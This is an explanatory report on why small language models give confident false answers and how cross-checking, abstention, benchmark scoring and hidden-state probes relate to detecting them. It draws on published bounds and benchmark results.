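# Detecting fabricated answers from small language models by cross-checking

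## Small language models, fabricated answers and routes to a fact

A small language model is a text-generating program compact enough to run on a laptop or a phone. When asked for a specific name, date or number that it has not stored, such a model often gives a plausible false one. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) used a benchmark question to ask Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards for his role in *In the Heat of the Night*. The model confidently named another actor instead of Rod Steiger, the actual winner.

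Nothing in that reply would make a reader suspicious unless they already knew the winner. An encyclopedia would settle the matter, but small models often run without access to one. The main alternative is cross-checking, which means obtaining the same fact in several ways and seeing whether the answers match, because a guess should vary more than a stored fact. But several ways of asking can lead to the same mistake, and then the answers match even though they are wrong.

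### Where small models run

The "1.7B" in the model's name means that it has 1.7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that the model then uses in every calculation. All of them have to be in working memory while the model runs, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains, so their count largely determines what hardware can run the model. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 70 GB according to *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2025), far more than a typical consumer device has. By the same arithmetic, Qwen3-1.7B needs about 3.4 GB at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. Kazei ran it at that precision on a single Apple computer with 16 GB of memory.

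Many people already have such a model on their devices. Apple's operating systems include one with 3 billion parameters. *Meet the Foundation Models framework* (2025), Apple's talk for app developers, gives its precision as 2 bits per parameter, which works out at roughly 0.75 GB. Google's Chrome browser can download Gemini Nano, which requires either more than 4 GB of graphics memory or 16 GB of ordinary memory and four processor cores, according to Google's *The Prompt API* (2025). *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) reports that a much smaller model, SmolLM2-360M, with 360 million parameters, takes about 120 milliseconds on a desktop processor to extract one relation from a text.

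There is no agreed cutoff between small and large language models, as *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) points out. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building a model into a phone app, puts it at 3 billion parameters. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) counts most models below 10 billion as small, and *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, goes up to about 20 billion. These numbers reflect much the same practical test, which is whether the model runs on hardware that one person might own. A workable definition of a small language model is one that has up to roughly 15 billion parameters and runs on a single consumer device or one modest graphics card. (At 4 bits each, 15 billion parameters take about 7.5 GB.) Some newer designs are hard to classify by parameter count. Apple's third generation of on-device models includes one with 20 billion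 parameters, which are all kept in flash storage, with only 1 to 4 billion active at a time.

The reasons people run models locally also tend to rule out a web search. Apple (2025) advertises its on-device model as private, usable offline and free to run. A web search needs a connection and sends at least part of the question off the device. Developers can still give the model tools, which are pieces of code that fetch outside information, and Apple recommends them partly because they can suppress hallucinations. But developers have to write and attach each tool. Without one, the model can draw only on the prompt and its parameters.

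Apple also warns that the model is "not designed for world knowledge or advanced reasoning". That is a good reason not to ask it for facts, but other tasks can also require them. One example in the talk is an app that writes travel itineraries, which name many places. The app fetches these places from Apple's map service. If a developer skipped that step, the model would generate restaurant names from its parameters, and some of those restaurants might not exist.

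### From a question to a name

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short groups of characters, often a word or part of one. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, about 152,000 of them for Qwen3-1.7B. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Recall from parameters consists only of this loop, with no table of award winners to look up. Anything the model retained from training about the 1968 ceremony affects its answer only by making some tokens more probable than others.

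Suppose that when the model reaches the winner's first name, it gives "Paul" a probability of 0.5, "Rod" 0.3 and "Warren" 0.2. (The numbers and the two rival names are invented.) Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it outputs "Paul" every time. Kazei used greedy decoding throughout, which makes each answer repeatable. Sampling instead draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same model with the same prompt starts the right name, "Rod", in about three runs out of ten.

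A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. With temperature $T$, the software replaces each probability $p_i$ by

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

At $T = 1$ the probabilities don't change. At $T = 0.5$ the three names get about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, so the most probable name becomes more likely. At $T = 2$ they get about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26, which are closer to equal. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Many systems also apply a top-K limit, which discards all but the K most probable tokens before the draw. The example settings in Google's documentation for Chrome extensions are a temperature of 1 and a top-K of 3, and with these a repeated question can get a different answer.

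None of these steps checks whether the model has learned the fact. A database returns an empty result when no record matches, but a language model always produces a token, because its probabilities add up to one whatever the question and the software always picks one of the options. The wording of the question also limits what kind of token fits. After "the award for Best Actor went to", almost any text continues with a person's name. A model can therefore correctly predict that an actor's name comes next, and even that it should be an actor of the 1960s, with little information about which one. A model that has learned the fact well might give "Rod" a probability of 0.95. Without the fact, the probability spreads over names that suit the period, but one of them still ranks highest, so the output is a name either way. That first name then becomes part of the input, and a fitting surname follows.

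Abstention means declining to answer, for example by replying "I don't know". The model generates a refusal token by token, like any other answer, so under greedy decoding a refusal appears only if its first token is more probable than the first token of any name. App software can make abstention even harder. Apple's framework lets a developer require output in a fixed structure and guarantees that the structure will be correct. If the structure has a year field that accepts only whole numbers, the model has to enter a whole number there and cannot reply "I don't know". The framework does not guarantee that the number is true. *Less Is More* lists correctly formatted output with wrong values among the typical failures of small models.

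### What counts as a fabricated answer

The wrong actor is an example of a fabricated answer, which is a specific, plausible and false answer that the model gives as if it had recalled it. "A well-known American actor" would be too vague to count. Three other kinds of error can look similar.

A learned falsehood is a false claim that appears in the training text, usually many times. Many people have written, for example, that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and a model that repeats this is accurately reproducing wrong sources. An outdated fact was true when the training text was written. A model whose training text stops in 2023 will name Rishi Sunak as Britain's prime minister, although he left office in July 2024. A model can also fail to follow a supplied document, giving a wrong answer when the right one is in the prompt. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari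 and Luqman, 2025) gives the example of a passage about plastic pollution harming marine life. Asked what harm the plastic does, the model replies that it disrupts recycling in cities. Readers can check this reply against the passage, without cross-checking the model's memory.

Fabricated answers are hard to distinguish from falsehoods the model learned in training. Some page in Qwen3's training text may credit the wrong actor with the 1968 award, and ruling that out would require searching the text, which outsiders usually cannot do. So an answer is often judged fabricated because it is unlikely that many people wrote down the same mistake. That inference is safer for an obscure birthday than for a famous quotation.

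Researchers mostly call these errors "hallucinations" or "confabulations", but neither term has a fixed meaning. Alansari and Luqman call content a hallucination if it is fluent but inaccurate or unsupported by outside evidence. This includes departures from a supplied document and even failures to follow instructions. They use "fabrication" only for claims that cannot be verified against real-world information, such as a named woman's journey to Mars, and they class a wrong capital city as a "factual contradiction". The wrong Best Actor would also be a contradiction under their scheme, but it is a fabricated answer under the definition above, which applies whether the invented thing contradicts a known record or has no record at all.

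Some definitions of hallucination are so broad that they change what a claim about it means. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, summarises a proof that hallucination is inevitable for any computable language model. The proof assumes a function that assigns one correct output to every input, and it counts any other output as a hallucination. For any given model, it then constructs a function that the model must get wrong for at least one input. By this definition, an honest "I don't know" is also a hallucination, because it differs from the correct output. The theorem may be valid, but it does not show that a model must invent an actor when it could decline to answer.

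Kazei prefers "confabulation" because "hallucination" suggests a false perception, and defines confabulation as "pattern-based reconstruction the model does not recognize as wrong". The definition is close to that of a fabricated answer, but it also makes a claim about the model's internal state, which nobody can confirm from the answer alone.

### Routes and agreement

A route is one way of obtaining the answer. Asking Qwen3-1.7B the 1968 question is one route, and looking up the ceremony in the Academy's records is another. Two routes agree when they give the same answer, ignoring differences in spelling and format, so "10 April 1968" agrees with "April 10, 1968". Names take more care because someone has to decide whether "Steiger" alone matches "Rod Steiger", and a loose rule will treat some answers as matching that a strict rule would not.

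| Route | How it would work for the 1968 award | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Same question again | Repeat the question several times with sampling switched on | The model alone |
| Other wording | "Which actor took the leading-role Oscar at the 1968 ceremony?" | The model alone |
| Other language | Ask in German and compare the names | The model alone, if it handles German |
| Related question | Ask in which year the actor just named won Best Actor | The model alone |
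| Other model | Put the question to a model from another developer | A second model, and memory for it |
| Outside record | Look up the ceremony in the Academy's records | A connection or a stored copy |

The first row depends on the decoding method, because under greedy decoding a repeated question normally gets the identical answer and so adds no information. In Alansari and Luqman's classification of detection methods, repeated questioning of one model falls under self-consistency and a look-up falls under retrieval. Other families in their scheme use more than the answers, such as the model's token probabilities or a separate classifier trained on labelled examples.

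### Scoring a check

A check uses the answers from several routes to decide whether to show or withhold an answer. In a made-up example, a small model answers five questions, then answers each one ten more times with sampling on. The suspicion score of an original answer is the share of its ten repeats that differ from it. Three of the original answers are right, with scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Two are wrong, with scores of 0.4 and 0.9.

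Coverage is the share of questions on which the check lets an answer through. If the user withholds every answer that scores above 0.5, three of the five pass, so coverage is 60%, and one of the three is wrong. With a stricter limit of 0.35, two answers pass and both are right, but coverage falls to 40%, leaving three questions unanswered. Both limits also withhold a correct answer that scored 0.6. Any check can reach a low error rate by letting almost nothing through, so an error rate means little without its coverage.

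AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures how well the scores separate wrong answers from right ones, without fixing a limit. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The example has two wrong and three right answers, which make six pairs. The wrong answer at 0.9 scores higher than all three right ones. The wrong answer at 0.4 scores higher than two of them but lower than the right answer at 0.6. The wrong answer therefore has the higher score in five of the six pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.83.

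AUROC compares pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so it doesn't depend on how common wrong answers are. A check could have the same AUROC of 0.83 for a model that gets 1% of questions wrong and for one that gets 90% wrong, but a user would have much less reason to trust the answers that pass the check in the second case.

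## Why a model that does not know a birthday gives one anyway

A question about someone's birthday has many plausible answers but only one correct one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for the first author's birthday: "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday? If you know, just respond with DD-MM." In three attempts it returned 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. Kalai's birthday is in the autumn, so all three dates are wrong, and the model never abstained even though the prompt asked for a date only if it knew.

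The model was DeepSeek-V3, which has about 600 billion parameters, roughly 350 times as many as Qwen3-1.7B, so small size can't be the whole explanation. The same researchers asked three chatbots from different companies for the title of Kalai's dissertation and got a different wrong title and a different wrong year from each. They blame both how models learn from text and how developers score them afterwards.

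### Facts that follow no rule

The statistical part of the argument goes back to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which distinguishes arbitrary facts from systematic ones. A model that has learned the rules of arithmetic can get a systematic fact right, such as that 572 is less than 120,523, without having seen that pair of numbers. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the publication year of *The Shining*, 1977, as an example of an arbitrary fact, which no rule can produce. Birthdays are also arbitrary, so if the training text doesn't state one, the model can only guess.

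A simple count can estimate how often that will happen. Suppose the training text states a birthday ten times: five times for Albert Einstein, three times for Marie Curie, and once each for two people with a newspaper obituary. Two of the ten statements, or 20%, are about people who appear only once. The Good–Turing method, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, uses this 20% as its estimate of the chance that the next birthday statement from the same kind of source is about someone new. People who appear once could easily have been left out of the sample, so their number indicates how many similar people the sample missed. Ten statements are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of statements.

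New people keep turning up in text, so a model that predicts text well has to leave room for them. Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability occur about that often, on average, in natural text. In the example, a calibrated model would devote about 20% of the birthday statements it writes to people who were not in its training text, and it could get their dates right only by luck. The 2023 result puts this as a lower bound:

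$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{share of facts seen once} \;-\; \text{miscalibration} \;-\; \text{small terms}.$$

The small terms shrink as the training text grows and as false possibilities increasingly outnumber true ones. The bound holds for at least 99% of training sets, even if the text contains no errors. The bound assumes that no unseen fact is far more probable than the others.

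This predicts that models will invent some kinds of fact more often than others. Kalai and Vempala imagine posts about who ate which sandwich where, and why. If half of such posts appear only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the ones it writes. Titles of books and articles appear in catalogues, CVs and other people's references, so few of them occur only once, and there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them. Since models invent titles anyway, Kalai and Vempala suggest that there are also other causes, such as limited capacity.

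### Judging an answer and producing one

The 2023 result didn't cover questions or the reply "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues added both in 2025 by comparing a model's task with an easier one, judging whether a given statement is valid. Any model that generates text can also do this easier task, because it assigns a probability to every statement and those above some threshold can count as valid. A model that generated only valid statements, as often as they occur in its training text, would judge validity almost perfectly. So a calibrated model can't reliably generate valid statements where nobody could reliably judge them, as with the birthday of a person the training text never mentions.

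To make this exact, let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors. The judge sees a half-and-half mixture of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and errors picked at random. It accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors. Then

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta .$$

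Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of the mixture that the judge gets wrong. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their total share of the training text.

To prove the bound, suppose the judge wrongly accepts a fraction $f$ of all errors. Each of these has a model probability above $1/|E|$, so the model generates them with a total probability of at least $f$. Suppose the judge also wrongly rejects valid statements that make up a share $g$ of the training text. By the definition of $\delta$, the model gives the rejected statements a total probability of at least $g - \delta$. Valid statements account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that, because each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, and the rest goes to errors.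 Adding the two amounts gives $\text{err} \ge f + g - |V|/|E| - \delta$. The judge's error rate on the mixture is $(f+g)/2$, which explains the factor of 2.

With questions included, the ratio $|V|/|E|$ becomes the largest number of valid replies to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. A birthday question has two valid replies, the true date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the ratio is about 0.005.

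A model with no information about a person's birthday might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date then gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. This is correct for every wrong date but incorrect for every true one, so the judge's error rate is one half. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero, and the bound is $2 \times 0.5 - 0.005$, or about 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, about 99.7%.

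A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. If birthday questions in the training text are always followed by a date, this model puts all its probability on a reply that never appears there. Its $\delta$ is 1, and the bound falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues give a more useful example, a program that answers a fixed set of questions using a database and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". It would never hallucinate either, but it would predict ordinary text poorly.

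Developers first train a model to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, the model's parameters are adjusted to make a large body of text as probable as possible. If the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities by one factor would improve the fit. Training that can make such an adjustment should therefore leave $\delta$ close to zero. There is some evidence for this from OpenAI's GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after the later stages. That test is much simpler than open questions about people, though.

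### One birthday in five

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues replace the judge's error rate with something countable. The singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the total number $N$ of training examples. With $|E_c|$ for the number of wrong answers to question $c$, their theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

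$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta .$$

Suppose 200,000 of a million birthday examples are singletons, a rate of 20%. The second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.118, so a perfectly calibrated model must get at least 7.7% of birthday questions wrong. With a billion examples and the same singleton rate, the third term drops to 0.005 and the bound rises to about 19%. The researchers' rule of thumb, that 20% singletons mean at least 20% hallucinated birthdays, is an approximation for very large training sets.

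The errors behind the 20% come from people who never appeared in the training data. The singletons only indicate how many such people there are, and a model might remember every birthday that it saw once. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get close to the bound, with an error rate of about 19.95% at a singleton rate of 20% in very large training sets. The model reaches that rate by memorising every answer in the data and guessing evenly among the dates for everyone else. This requires unlimited storage, so a real small model should do worse.

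Researchers disagree about how far to rely on the number. *Innovation* (2026) separates the claim that calibrated models hallucinate at all from the claim that they do so at a particular rate. It notes that one form of the 2023 bound gives no guarantee once the training text is large enough, which might suggest that more data could solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala remove this dependence on the amount of text by assuming that the unseen facts have fairly even probabilities. That assumption is reasonable for birthdays but less so for the 1968 Best Actor award, where the question rules out most names. If only 20 names are plausible, the second term in the theorem alone lowers the bound by 10 percentage points.

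Experiments support the direction of the effect better than its size. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) treated the 2023 bound as an equation and tried to fit its coefficients, but these varied widely with the type of model, its capacity and the data. They did find the expected relation between facts seen once, miscalibration and hallucination. When they miscalibrated models by giving more probability to well-learned facts, hallucination fell.

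The 2025 theorem also assumes, unrealistically, that the training text contains no errors and that users ask questions with the same frequencies as in training. Kalai and colleagues argue that dropping these assumptions should make errors more common, so the lower bound remains useful. That is plausible for false statements in the text, which a model can repeat. But if users ask mostly about famous people, the error rate could be well below the singleton rate.

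### Scoring that rewards a guess

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and give useful answers. This post-training could teach it to decline to answer when it lacks a fact, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A random birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so guessing scores 0.0027 points on average and abstaining scores 0. Over 10,000 such questions, a model that always guesses would score about 27 points more than one that always abstains, but would give about 9,973 false dates.

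Of ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined, nine give no credit for abstaining, and the tenth may give some. Their proposal is to charge for mistakes and to state the charge in the question. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would cost $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a chosen confidence level. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

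$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so answering improves the expected score only above that level of confidence. The penalty for a mistake is 1 point at $t = 0.5$, 3 at 0.75, and 9 at 0.9. The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but its own formula gives 3. A random birthday at $t = 0.5$ has an expected score of about −0.99. Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties.

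OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a companion article to the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, its benchmark of short factual questions.

| Result on SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

o4-mini is slightly better by accuracy alone. It answers 51 more questions per hundred than gpt-5-thinking-mini, which adds 2 right answers and 49 wrong ones. With a 1-point penalty for each mistake, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini −51. gpt-5-thinking-mini would come out ahead at any confidence level $t$ above about 4%.

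OpenAI gives no parameter counts, so the models called "mini" here may not be small by this report's definition. The comparison shows that one model can abstain far more than another at almost the same accuracy. It does not show that benchmarks made o4-mini guess, because the two models differ in other ways too. OpenAI grants that "evaluations themselves do not directly cause hallucinations". Benchmarks would have to influence models through developers, who choose training methods and decide which models to release partly by benchmark scores. This account of the incentives is sensible, but neither the paper nor the article tests it by training the same model under two scoring rules.

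### How much fits into 1.7 billion parameters

The theorem and the scoring argument apply to models of any size, but a smaller model has less room to store facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much room facts take up by training models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. Because the researchers had drawn almost all of these details at random, they could calculate how many bits a model must have stored to reach its accuracy. One bit records a choice between two equally likely options, and the day and month of a birthday take about 8.5 bits.

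After training on each fact 1,000 times, the models held about 2 bits per parameter, across model sizes and designs. At that rate, a model with 1.7 billion parameters holds 3.4 billion bits, or 425 MB. In principle this is enough for the day and month of 400 million birthdays, but only if the model stores nothing else, including the names. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks totals less than 14 billion bits, about four times what the model could hold.

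Less favourable conditions lower the figure considerably. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, their results work out as follows.

| Training and storage conditions | Bits per parameter | Total for 1.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures per fact | 2 | 3.4 billion bits |
| 1,000 exposures, then parameters compressed to 4 bits each | 0.7 | 1.2 billion bits |
| 100 exposures per fact | 1 | 1.7 billion bits |
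| 100 exposures, with seven parts useless text to one part useful | 0.05 | 85 million bits |

The 4-bit row matters for phones and laptops, where developers often compress models to make them fit. Compressing to 8 bits did not reduce capacity. Useless text reduced capacity by a factor of 20, but only by a factor of 2 when the researchers put a special token at the start of every useful passage. Morris and colleagues (2025) later estimated a higher capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, which would be 6.1 billion bits for a model of this size.

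A birthday that appears in only one obituary gets far fewer than 100 exposures, so a model may fail to store it even with spare capacity. Developers also remove duplicate pages from training text, so more facts appear only once.

### Recall scores by model size

These capacity figures come from facts about invented people. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 actual models on 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity, and later dropped 89 questions that were ambiguous or faulty. The questions range from the capital of Norway in the first tier to the country where Tadekho Hill lies (Canada) in the seventh. Another model marked each reply as right, wrong or a refusal. The overall score is the average over the seven tiers.

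| Model | Parameters | Overall | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.135 billion | 12.5% | 48% | 23% | 9% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 23.6% | 87% | 60% | 13% | 5% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 30.1% | 95% | 80% | 17% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 33.0% | 98% | 79% | 26% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 39.2% | 97% | 96% | 51% | 26% |
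| Phi-4 | 15 billion | 43.2% | 97% | 96% | 62% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | not published | 82.6% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 96% |

Across 93 models of known size, ten times as many parameters went with a score about 16 percentage points higher. SmolLM2-1.7B gets most common facts right but only about one in six in the third tier, which asks for facts such as the year Hunan Normal University was founded. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, those of the same size scored about the same regardless of release date, although small models improved quickly at reasoning over that period.

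Models were especially prone to fabricating dates. They answered questions about founding years wrongly 37–47% of the time, compared with less than 1% for capitals. Li's explanation is that almost any four-digit number looks plausible. Fame helped less with dates than with names. For prominent places and institutions, models gave the right name 73% of the time and the right year only 47%. A text about a famous bridge nearly always names it but seldom says when it opened.

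Li's scoring gives no points for a wrong answer or a refusal, so it rewards guessing, as Kalai and colleagues describe. (An earlier version penalized wrong answers. Li dropped the penalty after outside critics found that the paper misdescribed how it worked.) The effect is visible in the hardest tier, where SmolLM2-360M scored 18%, close to GPT-5.5's 20% and well above the 3% of the larger SmolLM2-1.7B. A 360-million-parameter model is very unlikely to have stored such obscure facts. Li attributes part of the scores in this tier to lucky or partly informed guesses and to about nine questions that were too easy.

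Whether smaller models fabricate more depends on what they do with questions they can't answer. Li reports that in the three hardest tiers, wrong answers rather than refusals made up 89–97% of the replies that were not correct from Google's smaller Gemma models. The share was 98–99% for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and 3–4% for GPT-5 mini and nano. Combining these shares with the accuracy scores gives a rough breakdown of all replies in those tiers.

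| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7% | 83–90% | 3–10% |
| GPT-5 nano | 2% | 3–4% | 94% |

GPT-4.1 has learned far more of these facts than GPT-5 nano but still gives more than ten times as many wrong answers. A model that has learned fewer facts has more chances to fabricate, but it can decline to answer in nearly all of those cases. OpenAI's older *Introducing SimpleQA* also found that the smaller models answered fewer questions correctly, but that o1-mini declined more often than the larger GPT-4o. OpenAI suggests that o1-mini's extra reasoning steps may have helped it recognise gaps in its knowledge.

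The 2025 article also claims that a small model can find it easier to recognise its limits. A model with no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one with a little has to work out which of its answers to trust. This holds when a model lacks a whole subject. Small models more often have patchy knowledge of a subject, as SmolLM2-1.7B's scores in the first three tiers suggest, and then they also have to work out which answers to trust. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5 nano, so the model's results do not establish that a model of 1.7 billion parameters can abstain as selectively.

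Frequent abstention can also hide facts that a model has stored. In the fifth tier, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15% of the questions and got 77% right. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, declined 85% and got 15% right. Li thinks the newer model probably still holds many of the facts it declined to give, though the test cannot confirm this.

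## How small models choose between refusing and inventing

A model can refuse to give a fact it has stored, or answer without having the fact, so something besides stored knowledge must influence whether it refuses. Two experiments from 2026 investigated that influence in small models. One used questions about real people and events, and examined the model's internal calculations just before it began to answer. The other used questions about tens of thousands of things that do not exist.

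### Refusals that depend on the date

The 1968 Oscar question comes from ConfabQA, a benchmark of 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Kazei sorted them into three groups according to the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends. The 143 well-known questions and the 153 obscure ones concern facts from before the cutoff, which the training text probably contained. The other 488 ask about later events. Simpler tests leave out the obscure group, which makes their results ambiguous. If all the old questions are easy and all the hard ones are about 2025, a detector that only spots recent years will seem to detect ignorance.

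Qwen3-1.7B answered 30.0% of the questions correctly, refused 18.8% and got 51.3% wrong.

| Group | Questions | Right | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 143 | 89 (62%) | 0 | 54 (38%) |
| Obscure | 153 | 51 (33%) | 0 | 102 (67%) |
| Post-cutoff | 488 | 95 (19%) | 147 (30%) | 246 (50%) |

All 147 refusals were replies to post-cutoff questions. The model got 156 of the older questions wrong and declined none, so a missing fact is not enough to trigger a refusal. Nearly every post-cutoff question names a year, and nearly every refusal opens with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". The trigger is therefore most likely the recent date, for which the model has learned a stock reply. Even that trigger is unreliable, since the model still gave 246 wrong answers to post-cutoff questions. Someone who sees it decline a question about 2025 might conclude that it can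 tell what it doesn't know, and then trust its answer about 1968 too much.

Some of the refusals are also false statements. When Kazei asked for the US Treasury Secretary in January 2025, the model replied that there was no Secretary of the Treasury. The grader counted this as a refusal, but when the model similarly denied that Ridley Scott had directed a sequel to *Gladiator*, the grader counted it as a wrong answer.

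Kazei put the same questions to Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B.

| Result on ConfabQA | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 30.0% | 31.9% | 30.6% |
| Right, before the cutoff | 47.3% | 69.6% | 80.7% |
| Right, after the cutoff | 19.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| Refusals among post-cutoff failures | 37.4% | 55.2% | 97.5% |

Overall accuracy is almost the same, but Llama answers more of the older questions correctly and refuses nearly every recent one. The published percentages imply that it refused about 25 of the 57 older questions it failed to answer correctly, so recency is not the only thing that triggers a refusal.

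The contrast is clearer on PopQA, a set of questions generated from Wikidata about subjects of varying popularity. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-1.7B each got about 16% right, but Llama refused 62.9% and Qwen 1.7%. Qwen therefore gave roughly 80 false answers per hundred questions, and Llama 20 to 25. Size doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3-4B is larger than Llama and refused only 1.6%. Kazei suggests that the cause is post-training. Meta tested what its Llama 3 models knew and generated refusals for questions they answered confidently but wrongly. The technical reports for Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step. This explanation is plausible, but the model families also differ in other ways. A proper test would change the post-training of a single family.

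### Confident wording in false answers

Checking the probabilities a model gave its own tokens takes little compute, but they were a poor guide to whether an answer was correct. Kazei scored each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The typical score was 0.90 for correct answers and 0.86 for the rest, and the two groups overlapped heavily. The five highest-scoring wrong answers all scored about 0.95 or higher. One named Theodore Roosevelt as the 27th US president, instead of William Howard Taft. Another credited *Three Colours: Blue* to Jean-Pierre Jeunet, instead of Krzysztof Kieślowski. Refusals scored just as high because they use stock phrases, which are easy to predict.

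Averaging token probabilities is part of the problem, because the average doesn't separate uncertainty about the fact from uncertainty about the wording. Most tokens in a full-sentence answer repeat the question or follow from grammar. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, nine with a probability of 0.99 and one, the first token of a guessed name, with 0.3. The geometric mean is 0.88. A correct answer with seven tokens at 0.99 and three at 0.65, because the model could have phrased the sentence differently, has a mean of 0.87.

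Looking only at the name would help in the first example, but not in every case. Roosevelt fits well in a sentence about an American president around 1909 because he held the office until that year. A model that has learned a strong association but not the exact fact can give the wrong name a high probability.

### Predicting a refusal before the first word

Two answers can look equally confident even though the model computed them differently. As Qwen3-1.7B processes a prompt, each of its 28 layers produces a hidden state, a list of 2,048 numbers, for every token. The model uses the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to compute the first token of its answer.

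*Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) compared hidden states for real and invented subjects in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. Phi-2 gave the correct height of New Zealand's Mount Cook, 3,724 metres, and a height of about 2,800 metres for Mount Silverhorn, which doesn't exist. Next-token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, was almost the same for both, at 2.14 and 2.36. (Entropy over several sampled answers is a different measure.) Tuomi then subtracted one hidden state from the other and looked at which words the difference favoured. The words on Mount Cook's side included "volcano" and "climbers", while those on Silverhorn's side were all round numbers, such as 1100 and 1200. Tuomi chose the pairs by hand, so they show that such a difference can exist but not how often it does.

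Kazei tested something similar on hundreds of questions with a linear probe. This is a simple classifier that gives every number $h_i$ in the hidden state a weight $w_i$ and predicts a refusal when

$$\sum_i w_i h_i + b > 0.$$

The weights and the constant $b$ come from questions whose outcome is already known. With only 784 questions, fitting 2,048 weights would mostly capture coincidences, so Kazei first compressed each state to 16 summary values. Kazei trained each probe on four-fifths of the questions and measured its accuracy on the remaining fifth.

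A probe can be accurate without revealing anything about the model. Of the 549 questions that Qwen3-1.7B did not answer correctly, it got 402 wrong and refused 147, so predicting "wrong" every time would be accurate 73.2% of the time. A classifier that sees only the question can do better, for example by using the presence of a recent year. Kazei built four such classifiers, one using the words and word pairs in the question and the others using features such as its length, the year it mentioned, its subject and its difficulty group. Only the probe's margin over the best of these is evidence that the hidden state adds information beyond those features.

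| Predicting refusal or wrong answer | Always the commoner outcome | Best question-only classifier | Probe | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | 7.4 |
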